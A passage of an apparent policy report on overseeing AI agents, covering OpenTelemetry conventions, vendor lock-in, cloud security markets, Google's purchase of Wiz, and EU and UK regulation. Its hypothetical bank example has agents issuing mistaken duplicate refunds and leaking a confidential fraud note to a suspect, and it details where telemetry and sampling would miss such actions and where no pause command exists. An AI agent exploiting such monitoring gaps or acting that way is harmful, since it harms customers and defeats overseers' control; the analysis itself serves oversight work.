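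In February 2023 Singh apologised for Datadog's failure to follow up on the request. He wrote that the company couldn't officially support the receiver, that the community should decide what to accept, and that Datadog would never try to compel anyone to withdraw code. The project accepted the receiver, and by September 2025 pkg.go.dev's *Datadog Receiver* (2025) listed it at the early "alpha" stage. These records show that the contribution stalled and later succeeded, but not that Datadog forced anyone to withdraw it, so the episode is weak evidence of foreclosure.

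The receiver could work without Datadog's support because much of Datadog's data comes from software on the customer's own machines. Grafana Labs' *Translate Datadog metrics into OTLP with the OpenTelemetry Collector and Grafana Alloy* explains that the customer can change the address to which that software sends its data. The customer can also use an OpenTelemetry tool to monitor programs on Linux computers without changing their source code. The bank can't do either with an agent that runs on vendor B's servers. It can record its own requests to the agent and the replies, but it depends on B for any record of the steps in between.

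### What still ties customers to a supplier

When a customer redirects its telemetry to a new supplier, its old records stay with the former one, and its searches, dashboards and alert rules may not work in the new product. Grafana Labs offers separate help with moving dashboards, alerts and service targets away from Datadog. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that products can index, search, display, retain and price the same telemetry differently. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells software that exports this telemetry, so it has little reason to understate portability.

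Published accounts of migrations seldom give the cost of each layer separately. The example below assumes that the bank runs 300 programs and that rebuilding one dashboard or alert rule takes half a day.

| Work needed to change supplier | Days with the supplier's own instrumentation | Days with OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Change how 300 programs send data | 600 | 10 |
| Rebuild 200 dashboards | 100 | 100 |
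| Rewrite and test 500 alert rules | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 950 | 360 |

In this example, OpenTelemetry cuts the work of switching by 62%. Dashboards and alert rules then make up 97% of the remaining work, up from 37% of the original total, so a supplier that wants to keep its customers has reason to concentrate on those features. AI translation could reduce the work further, though the bank would still have to test the results.

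Historical data takes longer to replace. If an alert compares today's refunds with those from the last 90 days, a new supplier can't run it properly until it has imported the old records or collected 90 days of new ones. The bank might pay both suppliers for three months while the new one collects records.

Customers can reduce this dependence by buying the layers separately. *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor* (Bertram, 2026) shows how to store an agent's telemetry with Microsoft and view it in Grafana. The bank could then replace Grafana without moving its history. If it replaced Microsoft's storage instead, it would probably have to rewrite the queries behind its Grafana charts.

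OpenTelemetry also lets customers try alternatives to Datadog without changing their applications, and SigNoz's migration guide, *Using the OpenTelemetry Datadog Receiver*, explains how. Customers can compare two suppliers on their own data before committing to either, which eases Anderson's problem of buyers who can't judge quality. Suppliers still advertise their openness while selling features that are harder to move. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry* promises to take in data "without lock-in", and on top of that data intake Datadog sells tools for recording who owns a service, who is on call and what to do when it fails.

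### The fields for AI agents

A common format is useful only if everyone uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes conventions that define each field's name and contents. It has been extending these to generative AI. One reason, according to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, is to avoid lock-in to vendors' formats.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, ID and version, the model it used, the conversation it was part of, and the tokens (pieces of text) it processed. Other fields identify the kind of operation, such as calling a tool or another agent. In the April 2026 version, the only fields always required in the record of a call to an agent are the operation and the AI provider. A platform must include the agent's name and ID only where they are available or applicable, so a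 valid record might not identify the agent. The provider's name may also be wrong, because software can reach one company's model through another company's interface.

The conventions are still unstable. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so that it could revise them independently, and Wang found no official release there in late August. Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* on December 4 that the project still classed everything in the repository as "Development", so names can change.

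A renamed field has already split the data. Greptime (2026) reports that "gen_ai.provider.name" replaced "gen_ai.system" in version 1.37, but OpenTelemetry told makers of existing instrumentation to keep emitting the old version unless users choose the new one. If platform B uses the old field and platform C the new one, an alert rule that searches only for the new name will miss every agent on B.

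Fields with the same name can also hold different quantities. Suppose two agents, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model, each read 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them from a cache of text the provider has already processed. OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens, while Anthropic would report 1,000 and list the cached tokens separately. The convention requires the full total, so Holloran advises developers to convert the numbers first. Otherwise, a limit of 5,000 input tokens would trigger an alert for the OpenAI agent but not the Anthropic one.

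Suppliers are working around these differences. OpenTelemetry's collector gained a component in May that converts AI telemetry to a consistent form, and Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers the same task for its customers. Some other tools use the correct field names but the wrong data types, or convert standard records back into their own format before storing them. A bank should inspect real records before relying on a vendor's claim of compatibility.

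Support is growing fastest among tools for developers. In October Anthropic began a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude Platform, including its managed agents (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). *OpenTelemetry Is Now a CNCF Graduate*, a post by a developer, says that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor already use OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. The conventions include names for 15 AI providers and services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but being listed doesn't prove that a platform emits the fields.

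Each new framework for building agents adds instrumentation work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to give much of this work to AI agents, which inspect a framework, write the instrumentation and check its output while engineers review the result. If this succeeds, vendors whose platforms emit no useful telemetry will have a weaker excuse in the effort required.

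### What a safety reviewer would miss

If all three of the bank's platforms adopted the conventions and passed on one trace number, an investigator could link both payment jobs to one complaint. The amount and the recipient would probably be missing, because tool arguments, prompts and replies are all optional, and Holloran notes that the default setting captures none of them.

That default protects customers' privacy. Prompts often contain personal information, and the staff who can read monitoring data may have no right to see a customer's messages. The bank could record the payment's reference number and amount without the conversation, or keep the full text in a separate store with tighter access controls. It would have to decide this before the accident, since nobody can recover details the software never recorded.

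The convention for model calls also puts automatic retries inside one span, so that the span's duration shows how long the user waited. If platform B recorded payment calls the same way and kept no separate record of each attempt, a safety reviewer, who needs to see every attempt, could mistake the two jobs for one slow payment.

Companies also discard telemetry to save money. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the output of coding agents as expensive to store and hard to understand. A bank that kept a random 10% of its traces would have a 90% chance of losing any particular trace it later needed. Keeping every trace that contains an error would preserve the trace of the double refund, because the first call timed out. It would not preserve the trace of the service agent passing a confidential fraud note to a suspect, because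 every step succeeded.

An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry warned in November. If a faulty update disabled the finance agent's instrumentation, the bank would see no suspicious payments while the agent kept making them. Staff could catch this by comparing the number of payments in the traces with the number in the ledger.

The conventions have more basic omissions. Forrester found in the spring that they could describe what happened inside an agent's run, but not which business policy applied to it or how an intervention should spread across platforms. They also didn't cover linking spans from different vendors' coordinating software. The bank could add its own fields for the policy and the responsible manager, but platforms A, B and C would each have to preserve them.

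The choice of fields gives some support to the weak-demand explanation. The conventions cover token counts and response times in detail, which helps the company that pays for an agent control its bill. The conventions have no comparable field to help the shop that lost money. This omission also has a reason unrelated to demand, since every agent uses tokens but only some make payments, and a general format can't cover every business.

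### Why better telemetry doesn't stop an agent

Telemetry describes an operation once it has begun, and OpenTelemetry doesn't define a command to pause an agent. Its conventions include a standard way to record an evaluator's verdict on an agent's work, but another program has to reach that verdict and act on it. Datadog's customers can remotely change the settings of collectors, which affects what they record about their agents but doesn't affect the agents themselves. The log formats that security teams use don't halt agents either.

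An alert can trigger an automatic response if another system accepts the command. Suppose the finance agent starts sending six mistaken refunds a minute. Its telemetry takes 30 seconds to arrive, and the alert rule runs within another minute. The agent will have sent nine refunds if the alert can pause it immediately, but 69 if an employee needs another ten minutes to find the right console and stop it. The telemetry is the same in both cases, so preventing the other 60 refunds depends on whether platform B lets the bank's monitoring tool pause the agent.

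Buyers want more than records. In February Forrester polled 47 technology vendors, and 40% reported customers who explicitly asked for a control plane or something equivalent when buying. But the conditions that made telemetry portable apply less to stop commands. Suppliers could share instrumentation and still compete on analysis, and customers could install it on their own machines without the platform owner's permission. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor has to build the stop command and decide who may use it.

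## Evidence from cloud security

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, storage and databases, and each sells tools that check whether customers have set these up safely. Independent suppliers sell the same kind of tool for all three clouds. Because the two groups' tools are much the same, this market is a more direct test than identity or observability of whether a platform owner provides less safety tooling when it would also cover a rival.

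### What a cloud security platform does

Suppose the bank runs its website on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud and keeps customer records in a database in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The machine accepts connections from the internet and runs an old program with a known flaw. A file on it contains a password for the database. Staff might give each problem low priority, but together the problems let an attacker break into the machine, find the password and copy the records. A tool that covered only one of the clouds would show only part of this route.

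A cloud security platform looks for such routes in three steps:

1. It asks each cloud for a list of the customer's resources, their settings and who may use them.
2. It compares the settings with a list of safe ones and checks the software for known flaws.
3. It connects the results and ranks the risks, so that staff see the route to the database before hundreds of less serious problems.

The tool needs permission to read a great deal. In Amazon's cloud, the customer creates a role, a set of permissions that another account can borrow, and lets the supplier's account borrow it. In Azure, the customer registers the supplier's application and lets it read the settings of everything the customer runs there. Google Cloud has a similar arrangement. Looking for flaws inside a virtual machine usually requires more access, because the tool must either run on the machine or copy its disk and examine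 the copy.

The customer grants these permissions through the same interfaces its own engineers use, so the supplier doesn't need a deal with Amazon or Microsoft. The customer can even let an outside tool shut down a virtual machine. Companies routinely shut machines down to save money, so cloud providers had to offer that command anyway.

Such access is dangerous if an attacker gets it. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who used credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole, a data company, between October 14 and 26, 2026. Qubole's customers had created roles that trusted this account. The attacker used those roles to list the customers' resources, collect secrets and open stored data. Cloud security suppliers rely on the same kind of trust, often across a customer's whole cloud, so a platform owner could reasonably argue for restricting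 them. The cloud owners have mostly left that decision to customers.

### Which owners covered their rivals' clouds

Microsoft moved first, announcing in 2017 that its security tool could protect machines in other clouds (*Azure Security Center extends advanced threat protection to hybrid cloud workloads*). It extended the tool's successor, Defender for Cloud, to Amazon's cloud in November 2021 and to Google's a few months later. Microsoft then called itself the only cloud provider with built-in protection for all three clouds.

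Google sells its Security Command Center in two editions. Google Cloud's *Google Security Command Center (SCC) H2 2025 Product Release Summary* (2026) describes Premium as protection for Google's own cloud and Enterprise as the edition that also covers other vendors' clouds. Amazon was the last to extend its security product to a rival's cloud. Its Security Hub began covering Azure on July 14, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026).

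The market shares in the table are Synergy Research Group's estimates of third-quarter spending on cloud infrastructure, as reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

| Cloud owner | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | When its own tool covered rivals' clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | Azure from July 2026, with more clouds promised |
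| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | Machines in other clouds from 2017, Amazon's cloud from November 2021 and Google's from early 2022 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | Other clouds by January 2026, in the Enterprise edition |

Amazon, the market leader, offered the least security coverage for rival clouds. Its tools began covering Azure more than four and a half years after Microsoft's began covering Amazon's cloud, which fits the theory that trailing firms favour compatibility. But the theory also predicts that Google, the smallest of the three, would offer the most, and Google didn't. The European Commission found that before Google bought Wiz, an independent supplier, it served users of other clouds only "to a limited extent". Microsoft already had a large security business that could sell to Amazon's customers, and that may have mattered more than its place in the cloud market. Three companies are too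 few to separate the two causes.

Customers seem to have persuaded Amazon to extend Security Hub to Azure. Michael Fuller, Amazon's director of security services, summarised their message as "Don't make me buy a different tool when I already have Security Hub", in SiliconANGLE's *AWS turns Security Hub into an AI and multicloud security control plane* (2026). Amazon now charges for each resource it monitors in either cloud, so a customer with 2,000 such resources at Amazon could pay up to 50% more in monitoring fees by adding 1,000 in Azure. Amazon was not responding to weak cloud sales, which grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, although its market share fell.

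Outside tools could inspect customers' Amazon accounts for years before Amazon's Security Hub could inspect Azure. This order doesn't fit the lock-in explanation well, because a leader protecting its customer base should extend its own tools to rivals' platforms before it lets outside tools into its own. Lock-in could still explain the delay in covering Azure, since a security tool that works only on Amazon's cloud makes a second cloud slightly harder to use. But if that was Amazon's plan, it worked poorly, because customers could buy the missing coverage from other vendors.

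Microsoft gives Amazon, its largest cloud rival, good access to information from Azure. Amazon's Security Hub checks an Azure resource soon after it changes, while many outside tools check a customer's settings once a day. If an employee exposed a machine to the internet at 9 a.m. and corrected the mistake at 5 p.m., Security Hub would detect the exposure, but a tool that ran at midnight would miss it.

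Amazon's reach is narrower for fixing problems and for covering AI. Customers give Security Hub read-only access to Azure, so it can report an exposed machine there but can't use that access to fix the exposure. According to Constellation Research's *AWS fleshes out Security Hub with AI workload protection, Microsoft Azure support* (2026), Security Hub's new inventory of AI systems covers models and agents in customers' Amazon accounts. For Azure, Amazon listed virtual machines, container images (packaged programs), small on-demand programs and user identities. The bank could therefore see its Azure machines in Amazon's console, but Amazon promised no coverage of its Azure agents in the July announcement.

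The same release added protection against "cost harvesting", in which thieves use stolen credentials to run AI models at the customer's expense. The buyer pays for this harm directly, and the weak-demand explanation predicts that vendors will deal with such harms first.

### How Wiz grew by covering every cloud

Independent suppliers were selling security tools for several clouds well before Amazon did. Two of them were successful enough that larger security companies bought them in 2018. Check Point bought Dome9, and Palo Alto Networks bought RedLock. Neither buyer owned a major cloud, so they had little reason to favour one cloud over another.

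Wiz, started in Israel in 2020, grew much larger. Its founders had worked together at Adallom, a cloud security company that Microsoft bought in 2015. Wiz connected to a customer's clouds through the permissions described above, so the customer could get an initial assessment of its risks without installing software on every machine.

Investors had valued Wiz at $12 billion by the time Google agreed to buy it in March 2025, according to ITPro's *European Commission clears Google's Wiz acquisition*. Media reports summarised in Particle News' *Google closes $32 billion Wiz deal, its largest acquisition to date* put its annual recurring revenue at about $1 billion or more in 2025, five years after it started. Wiz says on its website, in *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, that its customers include more than 65% of the Fortune 100. Wiz was thus thriving as an independent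 company while all three cloud owners sold a competing product, much as the competition view predicts.

Google tried to buy Wiz for $23 billion in 2024, but Wiz refused and said it intended to go public. Techzine's *Google closes $32B Wiz deal, its largest acquisition ever* (2026) gives another reason for the refusal: the two sides couldn't agree on whether Wiz would remain a separate unit or become fully part of Google Cloud. Google later offered $32 billion, 39% more, and completed the purchase on March 11, 2026. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and five other countries had cleared it without conditions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), an announcement by Google's lawyers.

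When Google bought Wiz, much of what it paid for was access to other cloud companies' customers. If Wiz earns $1 billion a year in revenue, divided among clouds in proportion to total spending on each, only about $160 million comes from protecting Google's cloud. Google would put the other $840 million at risk if it made Wiz stop covering rivals.

That is a strong reason for Google to keep Wiz open, but $840 million is small beside Google's cloud business, which had annualized sales of $123 billion in the third quarter. An extra 0.7% of cloud sales would replace all of it. Ending Amazon coverage abruptly probably wouldn't produce those sales, because a bank that pays Amazon $20 million a year and Wiz $500,000 would replace Wiz and stay with Amazon. Google could do better by letting Wiz's coverage of rival clouds gradually fall behind. If Wiz covered each new Google service on its first day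 and the Amazon equivalent three months later, customers might come to think Google's cloud was safer without ever blaming Wiz.

### Why the European Commission allowed the purchase

The European Commission approved Google's acquisition of Wiz on February 10, 2026, in case M.11964, after the short first-phase review that most mergers receive. In *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026), it explained that Google stood behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure. It also found that customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google bundled Wiz with its other products or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds. The Commission examined whether Wiz would give Google commercially sensitive information about competing cloud providers, and concluded that the information wasn't sensitive and that other security companies could generally obtain it.

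The argument about switching is reasonable for this product. A new supplier can connect to the bank's clouds while the old supplier's product is still running and read the current settings directly from them. The bank would still have to rebuild its rules, its reports and the connections to its repair process. Civil society groups told the Commission that these costs are substantial, but nobody seems to have published a figure.

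The argument about data is less certain. Wiz's customers have given it a detailed picture of what they run at Amazon and Microsoft, which would be useful to Google's salespeople even if Google's rivals lose no secrets to Wiz. Other security companies can see the same information, but most of them don't sell cloud services. Google may well keep the information from its sales staff, but the Commission's announcement contains no commitment to do so.

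The Commission also might not have reviewed the deal, because Wiz's turnover was too low to meet the EU's merger thresholds, even at a price of $32 billion. It took the case after Google asked it to, which Google could do because at least three member states (Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden) could review the deal under their own laws. Young companies that sell agent controls will often have little turnover too, so a platform owner could buy one with less scrutiny than Google received.

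### The case against the purchase

Five organisations condemned the decision in a joint statement, the Open Markets Institute's *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*. They argued that Wiz mattered because it was neutral between clouds, and that Google would have the ability and the incentive to favour its own services. They also objected that the Commission had focused too narrowly on market shares and prices. They said it should have opened a full investigation into less visible matters such as technical quality and trust.

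One of the five, the Dutch research group SOMO, had made a similar case before the decision, warning in *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* that Google could adapt Wiz's products and plans to its own cloud strategy. SOMO counted at least 43 companies that Google bought between 2019 and 2025.

MediaLaws' *EU clearance of Google/Wiz*, a legal commentary, notes that Google had already bought three other security companies, Chronicle, Siemplify and Mandiant. It argues that a customer might be able to replace Wiz alone but find it much harder to replace a single product that combines all four. The Commission hadn't published its full decision when MediaLaws wrote, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the Commission had considered this.

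MediaLaws also raises the concern that if the best way to make money from a cloud security company is to sell it to a cloud owner, investors will prefer start-ups that fill gaps in the owners' products over ones that compete with them. This is plausible, but the price of Wiz could also have the opposite effect. Google paid $32 billion for a company whose main attraction was that it worked across rival clouds, which gives other founders a good reason to build similar products, though they might then sell them to a cloud owner too.

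Amazon sells a product from Upwind, a smaller competitor of Wiz, through its Security Hub console, even though the product overlaps with Amazon's own tools. This suggests that independent vendors still have room to compete. AWS's *We invited a direct competitor into Security Hub Extended. Here's why* says that customers kept asking for Upwind and that the two companies are closing multi-million dollar deals together. This fits Farrell and Weiser's reasoning, since a better security tool makes Amazon's cloud more attractive.

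Upwind puts a sensor in the kernel of the customer's Linux machines. The customer installs it, so Upwind needs no special permission of the kind that security companies fought over on Windows. But Upwind depends on Amazon for this sales channel. Amazon sends the bill, runs the console and chooses who appears in it. The list of 14 launch partners that AWS published on March 10 included Upwind but not Wiz, which joined Google the next day. Many other security companies were missing too, so the list is poor evidence that Amazon was punishing anyone.

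### Wiz since the purchase

When Google announced the deal, it promised that Wiz would keep working on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, and it repeated the promise when it took over. Wiz's head of partner sales gave similar assurances in a September interview, as companies tend to do after a takeover, saying that Wiz's approach to multiple clouds hadn't changed and that its partner programme was independent of Google (Alspach, 2026, *Wiz Unveils MSP Program To Boost Cloud, AI Managed Security Services*).

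Wiz's actions are better evidence. In the Qubole investigation, seven months after the purchase, Wiz's researchers traced an attacker through several customers' Amazon accounts and then published advice on how to find similar attacks. Wiz clearly still works on Amazon's cloud and puts effort into protecting it, but the investigation doesn't show whether it works as well there as on Google's. A useful test would compare how long Wiz takes to cover each new service from Amazon, Microsoft and Google before and after March 2026.

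Customers don't appear to have left Wiz in large numbers, though the published figures can't rule it out. Google Cloud's chief executive said in October that more than 95% of Wiz customers were adopting its AI features (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*), but that percentage covers only the customers Wiz still has. Amazon describes one large company that replaced its cloud security platform with Upwind, but doesn't name the old platform. The company switched for better monitoring of running programs and simpler pricing, so even if the old platform was Wiz, the company may not have left because of Wiz's new owner.

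Nine months is also a short time. Many large customers buy security software on contracts of a year or more, so some haven't yet had to decide whether to renew, and Google has good reason to behave well until they decide.

### A log format that Amazon backed

Security logs have the same naming problem as telemetry from AI agents. The address a request came from is "sourceIPAddress" in Amazon's activity logs and "ipAddress" in Microsoft's sign-in logs. In August 2022 Amazon and Splunk, together with more than a dozen other companies, announced the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives security events common names and a common structure.

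If 21 security products each had to send findings to five analysis tools, engineers would need to write 105 translations. With a common format, they would need only 26, one for each product and each tool.

Amazon helped to start OCSF, although Katz and Shapiro's model would lead us to expect the cloud leader to resist a shared format. But Amazon led in renting computers, and the format mattered most for analysing security records. Microsoft and Google both sold their own products for that, and neither was among OCSF's founders. In that market, Amazon looked more like a challenger forming an alliance. It could also rent storage to companies that collect security records from many products.

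Amazon now uses OCSF to bring its partners' findings into Security Hub. The format makes the same findings easier for a customer to send elsewhere, but it also makes Amazon's console a more convenient place to gather them. Like OpenTelemetry, OCSF standardises the records but not the customer's rules for responding to them.

Splunk's owner, Cisco, mainly sells networking equipment and has no cloud to rival Amazon's, so it gains little by making Splunk work badly on any cloud. But it can still work more closely with one cloud provider than with others. On November 30, 2026, Cisco announced a version of Splunk for Amazon's cloud that the two companies had developed together (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco, AWS Aim To 'Democratize' Enterprise Security With New Agentic Splunk Offering*). A customer on Azure might reasonably wonder when it will get the same features. Wiz's customers have a bigger worry,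 because Wiz's owner would like them to change clouds.

### What this means for independent oversight of agents

Independent suppliers and Microsoft were covering several clouds long before Amazon did, and Wiz, the most successful independent, now belongs to Google. So a market can produce a good portable control without help from the leader, Amazon, and still lose the neutral company that sold it. Wiz has so far remained portable, so a bank that moves its website from Amazon to Microsoft can keep using it.

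Agent oversight will be harder to build this way because the suppliers start with less access. Wiz could grow quickly because every cloud already let customers give outside tools permission to read their settings. An outside tool gets much less access to an agent that runs inside Salesforce or SAP. The bank's finance agent would be easier to oversee if it ran on a platform like Amazon Bedrock, where customers can already give an outside tool permission to list or delete agents.

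Cloud providers let customers give outside tools permission to shut down virtual machines, even though someone who misused that permission could take a bank's website offline. They allowed this because customers needed it for ordinary work. If companies start routinely pausing agents to control their bills or install updates, platforms may offer a pause command for the same reason, and oversight tools could use it too.

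The conflict of interest will probably be sharper for AI agents than in cloud security. Wiz now describes its product as protection for AI applications as well as clouds, and Google, its owner, sells its own agent platform. A bank that used Wiz to monitor agents at Amazon and Microsoft would be relying on a company that wants to replace both as the bank's supplier. Upwind, which is still independent, plans to monitor the tools that agents use, and a cloud company may want to buy it for the same reason Google bought Wiz. Google owned Wiz less than two years after Wiz turned down a $23 billion offer, so a bank that chooses an independent supplier today could see one of its platform vendors buy that supplier before the contract ends.

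## Standards, contracts and laws that could raise supply

A bank that fears a platform vendor will buy its independent supplier can ask the supplier for the right to end their contract if it is sold to one. But that right can't make platform B build a stop command, and the best way to get one depends on why B hasn't built it. If B is protecting lock-in, a law could force it to open its interfaces. If competition is already working, governments should mostly wait, but prevent platform owners from buying their competitors. If outsiders bear the harm, audits and liability should do more.

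### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act is a broad attempt to make cloud services easier to leave. Its switching rules took effect on September 12, 2025. They cover companies that rent out computing, platforms or software over the internet to customers in the EU, and they apply regardless of the provider's size, as Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* notes. The main rules are:

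- A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible.
- The customer can take its data with it, including metadata that its use of the service generated, but not the provider's trade secrets.
- From January 12, 2027, the provider can't charge for switching. If a customer uses two providers side by side, each can charge only what it costs to transfer the data.
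- Providers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces, free of charge, to customers and to the providers they are moving to.

The Act doesn't mention AI agents, but it probably covers most agent platforms because they are cloud services. If so, the bank could take its agents' logs when it left platform B. It could probably take its permissions and security settings too, because the Act's preamble includes these in a customer's digital assets. But the Act doesn't ensure that a rule exported from B will mean the same thing on another platform.

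The Act is less useful to a bank that wants to stay with B and monitor it from outside. The open interfaces are for moving data and making services work together, and nothing in the Act clearly obliges B to accept a pause command from another company's console. The Act also doesn't require providers to develop new technology or compromise the security of their services.

So far the Act has most clearly affected fees and data transfer. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that Amazon and Microsoft will extend to Britain the interoperability standards they adopted to comply with the Act. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that abolishing transfer fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should tackle product bundles instead. The argument probably holds for agent controls.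 If the bank had 20 terabytes of audit records and paid 9 cents a gigabyte to move them, the transfer would cost $1,800, compared with the $150,000 assumed earlier for rebuilding its controls.

### Forced access to Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets the European Commission order the largest technology companies ("gatekeepers") to open certain products to rivals. On July 16, 2026, the Commission used this power to order Google to open Android, its phone operating system, to other companies' AI assistants.

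Google's assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen and operate other apps. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google must give rival assistants free and equally effective access to 11 Android features that make this possible. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant open an app in a hidden window and, for example, order groceries while the user does something else. When Google adds a function to any of these features for its own services, it must give rivals access to that function at the same time.

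Five of the 11 features are especially sensitive because they let an assistant act in other apps or read data from them. Google may limit these to assistants that pass a certification process:

1. Google publishes draft conditions by February 1, 2027, consults the Commission and other companies, and publishes the final version by May 1.
2. A developer applies for certification, which Google or an independent certifier can grant.
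3. The certifier decides within four weeks. Google can set privacy, security and integrity standards but can't add commercial conditions.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies would benefit.

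Anderson found that evaluators paid by vendors have a reason to be lenient. Google has a reason to be strict, because each assistant it certifies competes with Gemini. The four-week limit prevents long delays, but Google could still write conditions that suit its own product.

A similar order for agent platforms would let an outside console do whatever the platform's own console can do. If B's staff could pause the finance agent from B's console, the bank could pause it from another vendor's console. But the order wouldn't help the bank pause the agent if B's own console had no pause command.

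The argument for forced access is also stronger for phones. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, points out that people generally carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work on it can't reach the phone's owner. A bank with three agent platforms can put its next agent on another platform. But it can't easily move an agent that is already running, and only the platform that runs that agent can offer a command to pause it.

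The Android decision hasn't yet changed what users can do. Google has until August 1, 2027 to comply with most of it, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The decision is legally binding, but this type of proceeding doesn't lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

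### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud and business software

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission named Amazon and Microsoft gatekeepers for their cloud services, AWS and Azure. According to Data Governance Signal, it found that proprietary features make switching difficult and that heavy investment in AI reinforces customers' dependence. The companies have six months to comply. *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that AWS will appeal and that Microsoft accused the Commission of ignoring Google's growing power.

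The Android decision doesn't extend to agents at AWS and Azure, because the duty behind it applies only to features controlled through an operating system or a virtual assistant. Another DMA rule may be more useful, because it entitles businesses, and outside firms they authorise, to free, continuous, real-time access to data generated by their use of a gatekeeper's service. If that includes agents' logs, the bank could demand a live feed for its monitoring tool. The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. SAP and Salesforce aren't gatekeepers, so neither rule applies to them.

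Britain has relied more on persuasion. The CMA found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft, which each account for up to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services, had significant market power in that market. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from both instead of opening formal investigations. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that customers had asked for easier ways to control applications across clouds, "for example via a single interface". The companies promised to connect their data centres directly, give rivals a clear process for requesting interoperability features and drop transfer fees for customers who switch.

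*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had dropped the fees and delivered the direct connections, starting with Google. But the CMA also wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. In November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers on identity management and on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. These inquiries concern cloud computing in general, but agents need the same login systems.

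Some rivals doubt that voluntary commitments will achieve much. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, as saying that arrangements outside the formal regime "will not provide real impact". Still, Amazon told the CMA in March that it would keep working on a way to manage several clouds, and that commitment, as well as customers' requests, may be why its Security Hub began covering Azure in July.

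The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, which could go further because it would allow binding rules. The CMA plans to check early whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) reports that the CMA also plans to examine how outside developers could connect their software to Microsoft's more easily. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says that all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable.

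### Waiting, and controlling mergers

If competition works, regulators should be patient, because forced access could fix problems that vendors were about to solve anyway. Waiting has produced good portable controls in cloud security and telemetry, but they took years to arrive. Scott Morton argues that patience is risky in AI because one company could dominate the market before regulators react. European and American authorities spent more than a decade on Google's dominance of search, largely without success. But her argument concerns consumer assistants, and business customers who already use several platforms are harder for one company to capture.

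Merger control can keep suppliers independent while competition develops. The European Commission cleared Google's purchase of Wiz without conditions. But in 2020 it let Google buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit only after Google promised to keep Fitbit users' health data separate from its advertising business and to keep Android working with rival devices. The promises last ten years, and an independent trustee monitors them.

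Similar conditions would make sense when a platform owner buys a supplier of agent controls. The owner could promise to cover rivals' new features as quickly as its own, and to keep its sales staff from seeing the data the tool collects about customers' agents on rival platforms. But the Commission can require conditions only if it finds that the merger would harm competition, and it found no such harm in the Wiz case.

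### Audit rights and liability

Strong audits rank above portability in Burnat and Davidson's model, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already creates something close to an audit right. The Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports an important function, the contract must let the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier. The contract must also include an exit plan with a transition period. European supervisors directly oversee suppliers they consider critical, and their first list, published in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and SAP.

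These powers could be used to find out whether a vendor keeps complete records of its agents, even if the bank never checks. But they exist to keep financial firms running, so an auditor might spend weeks checking whether platform B could survive a power cut without asking about the shop that lost £240.

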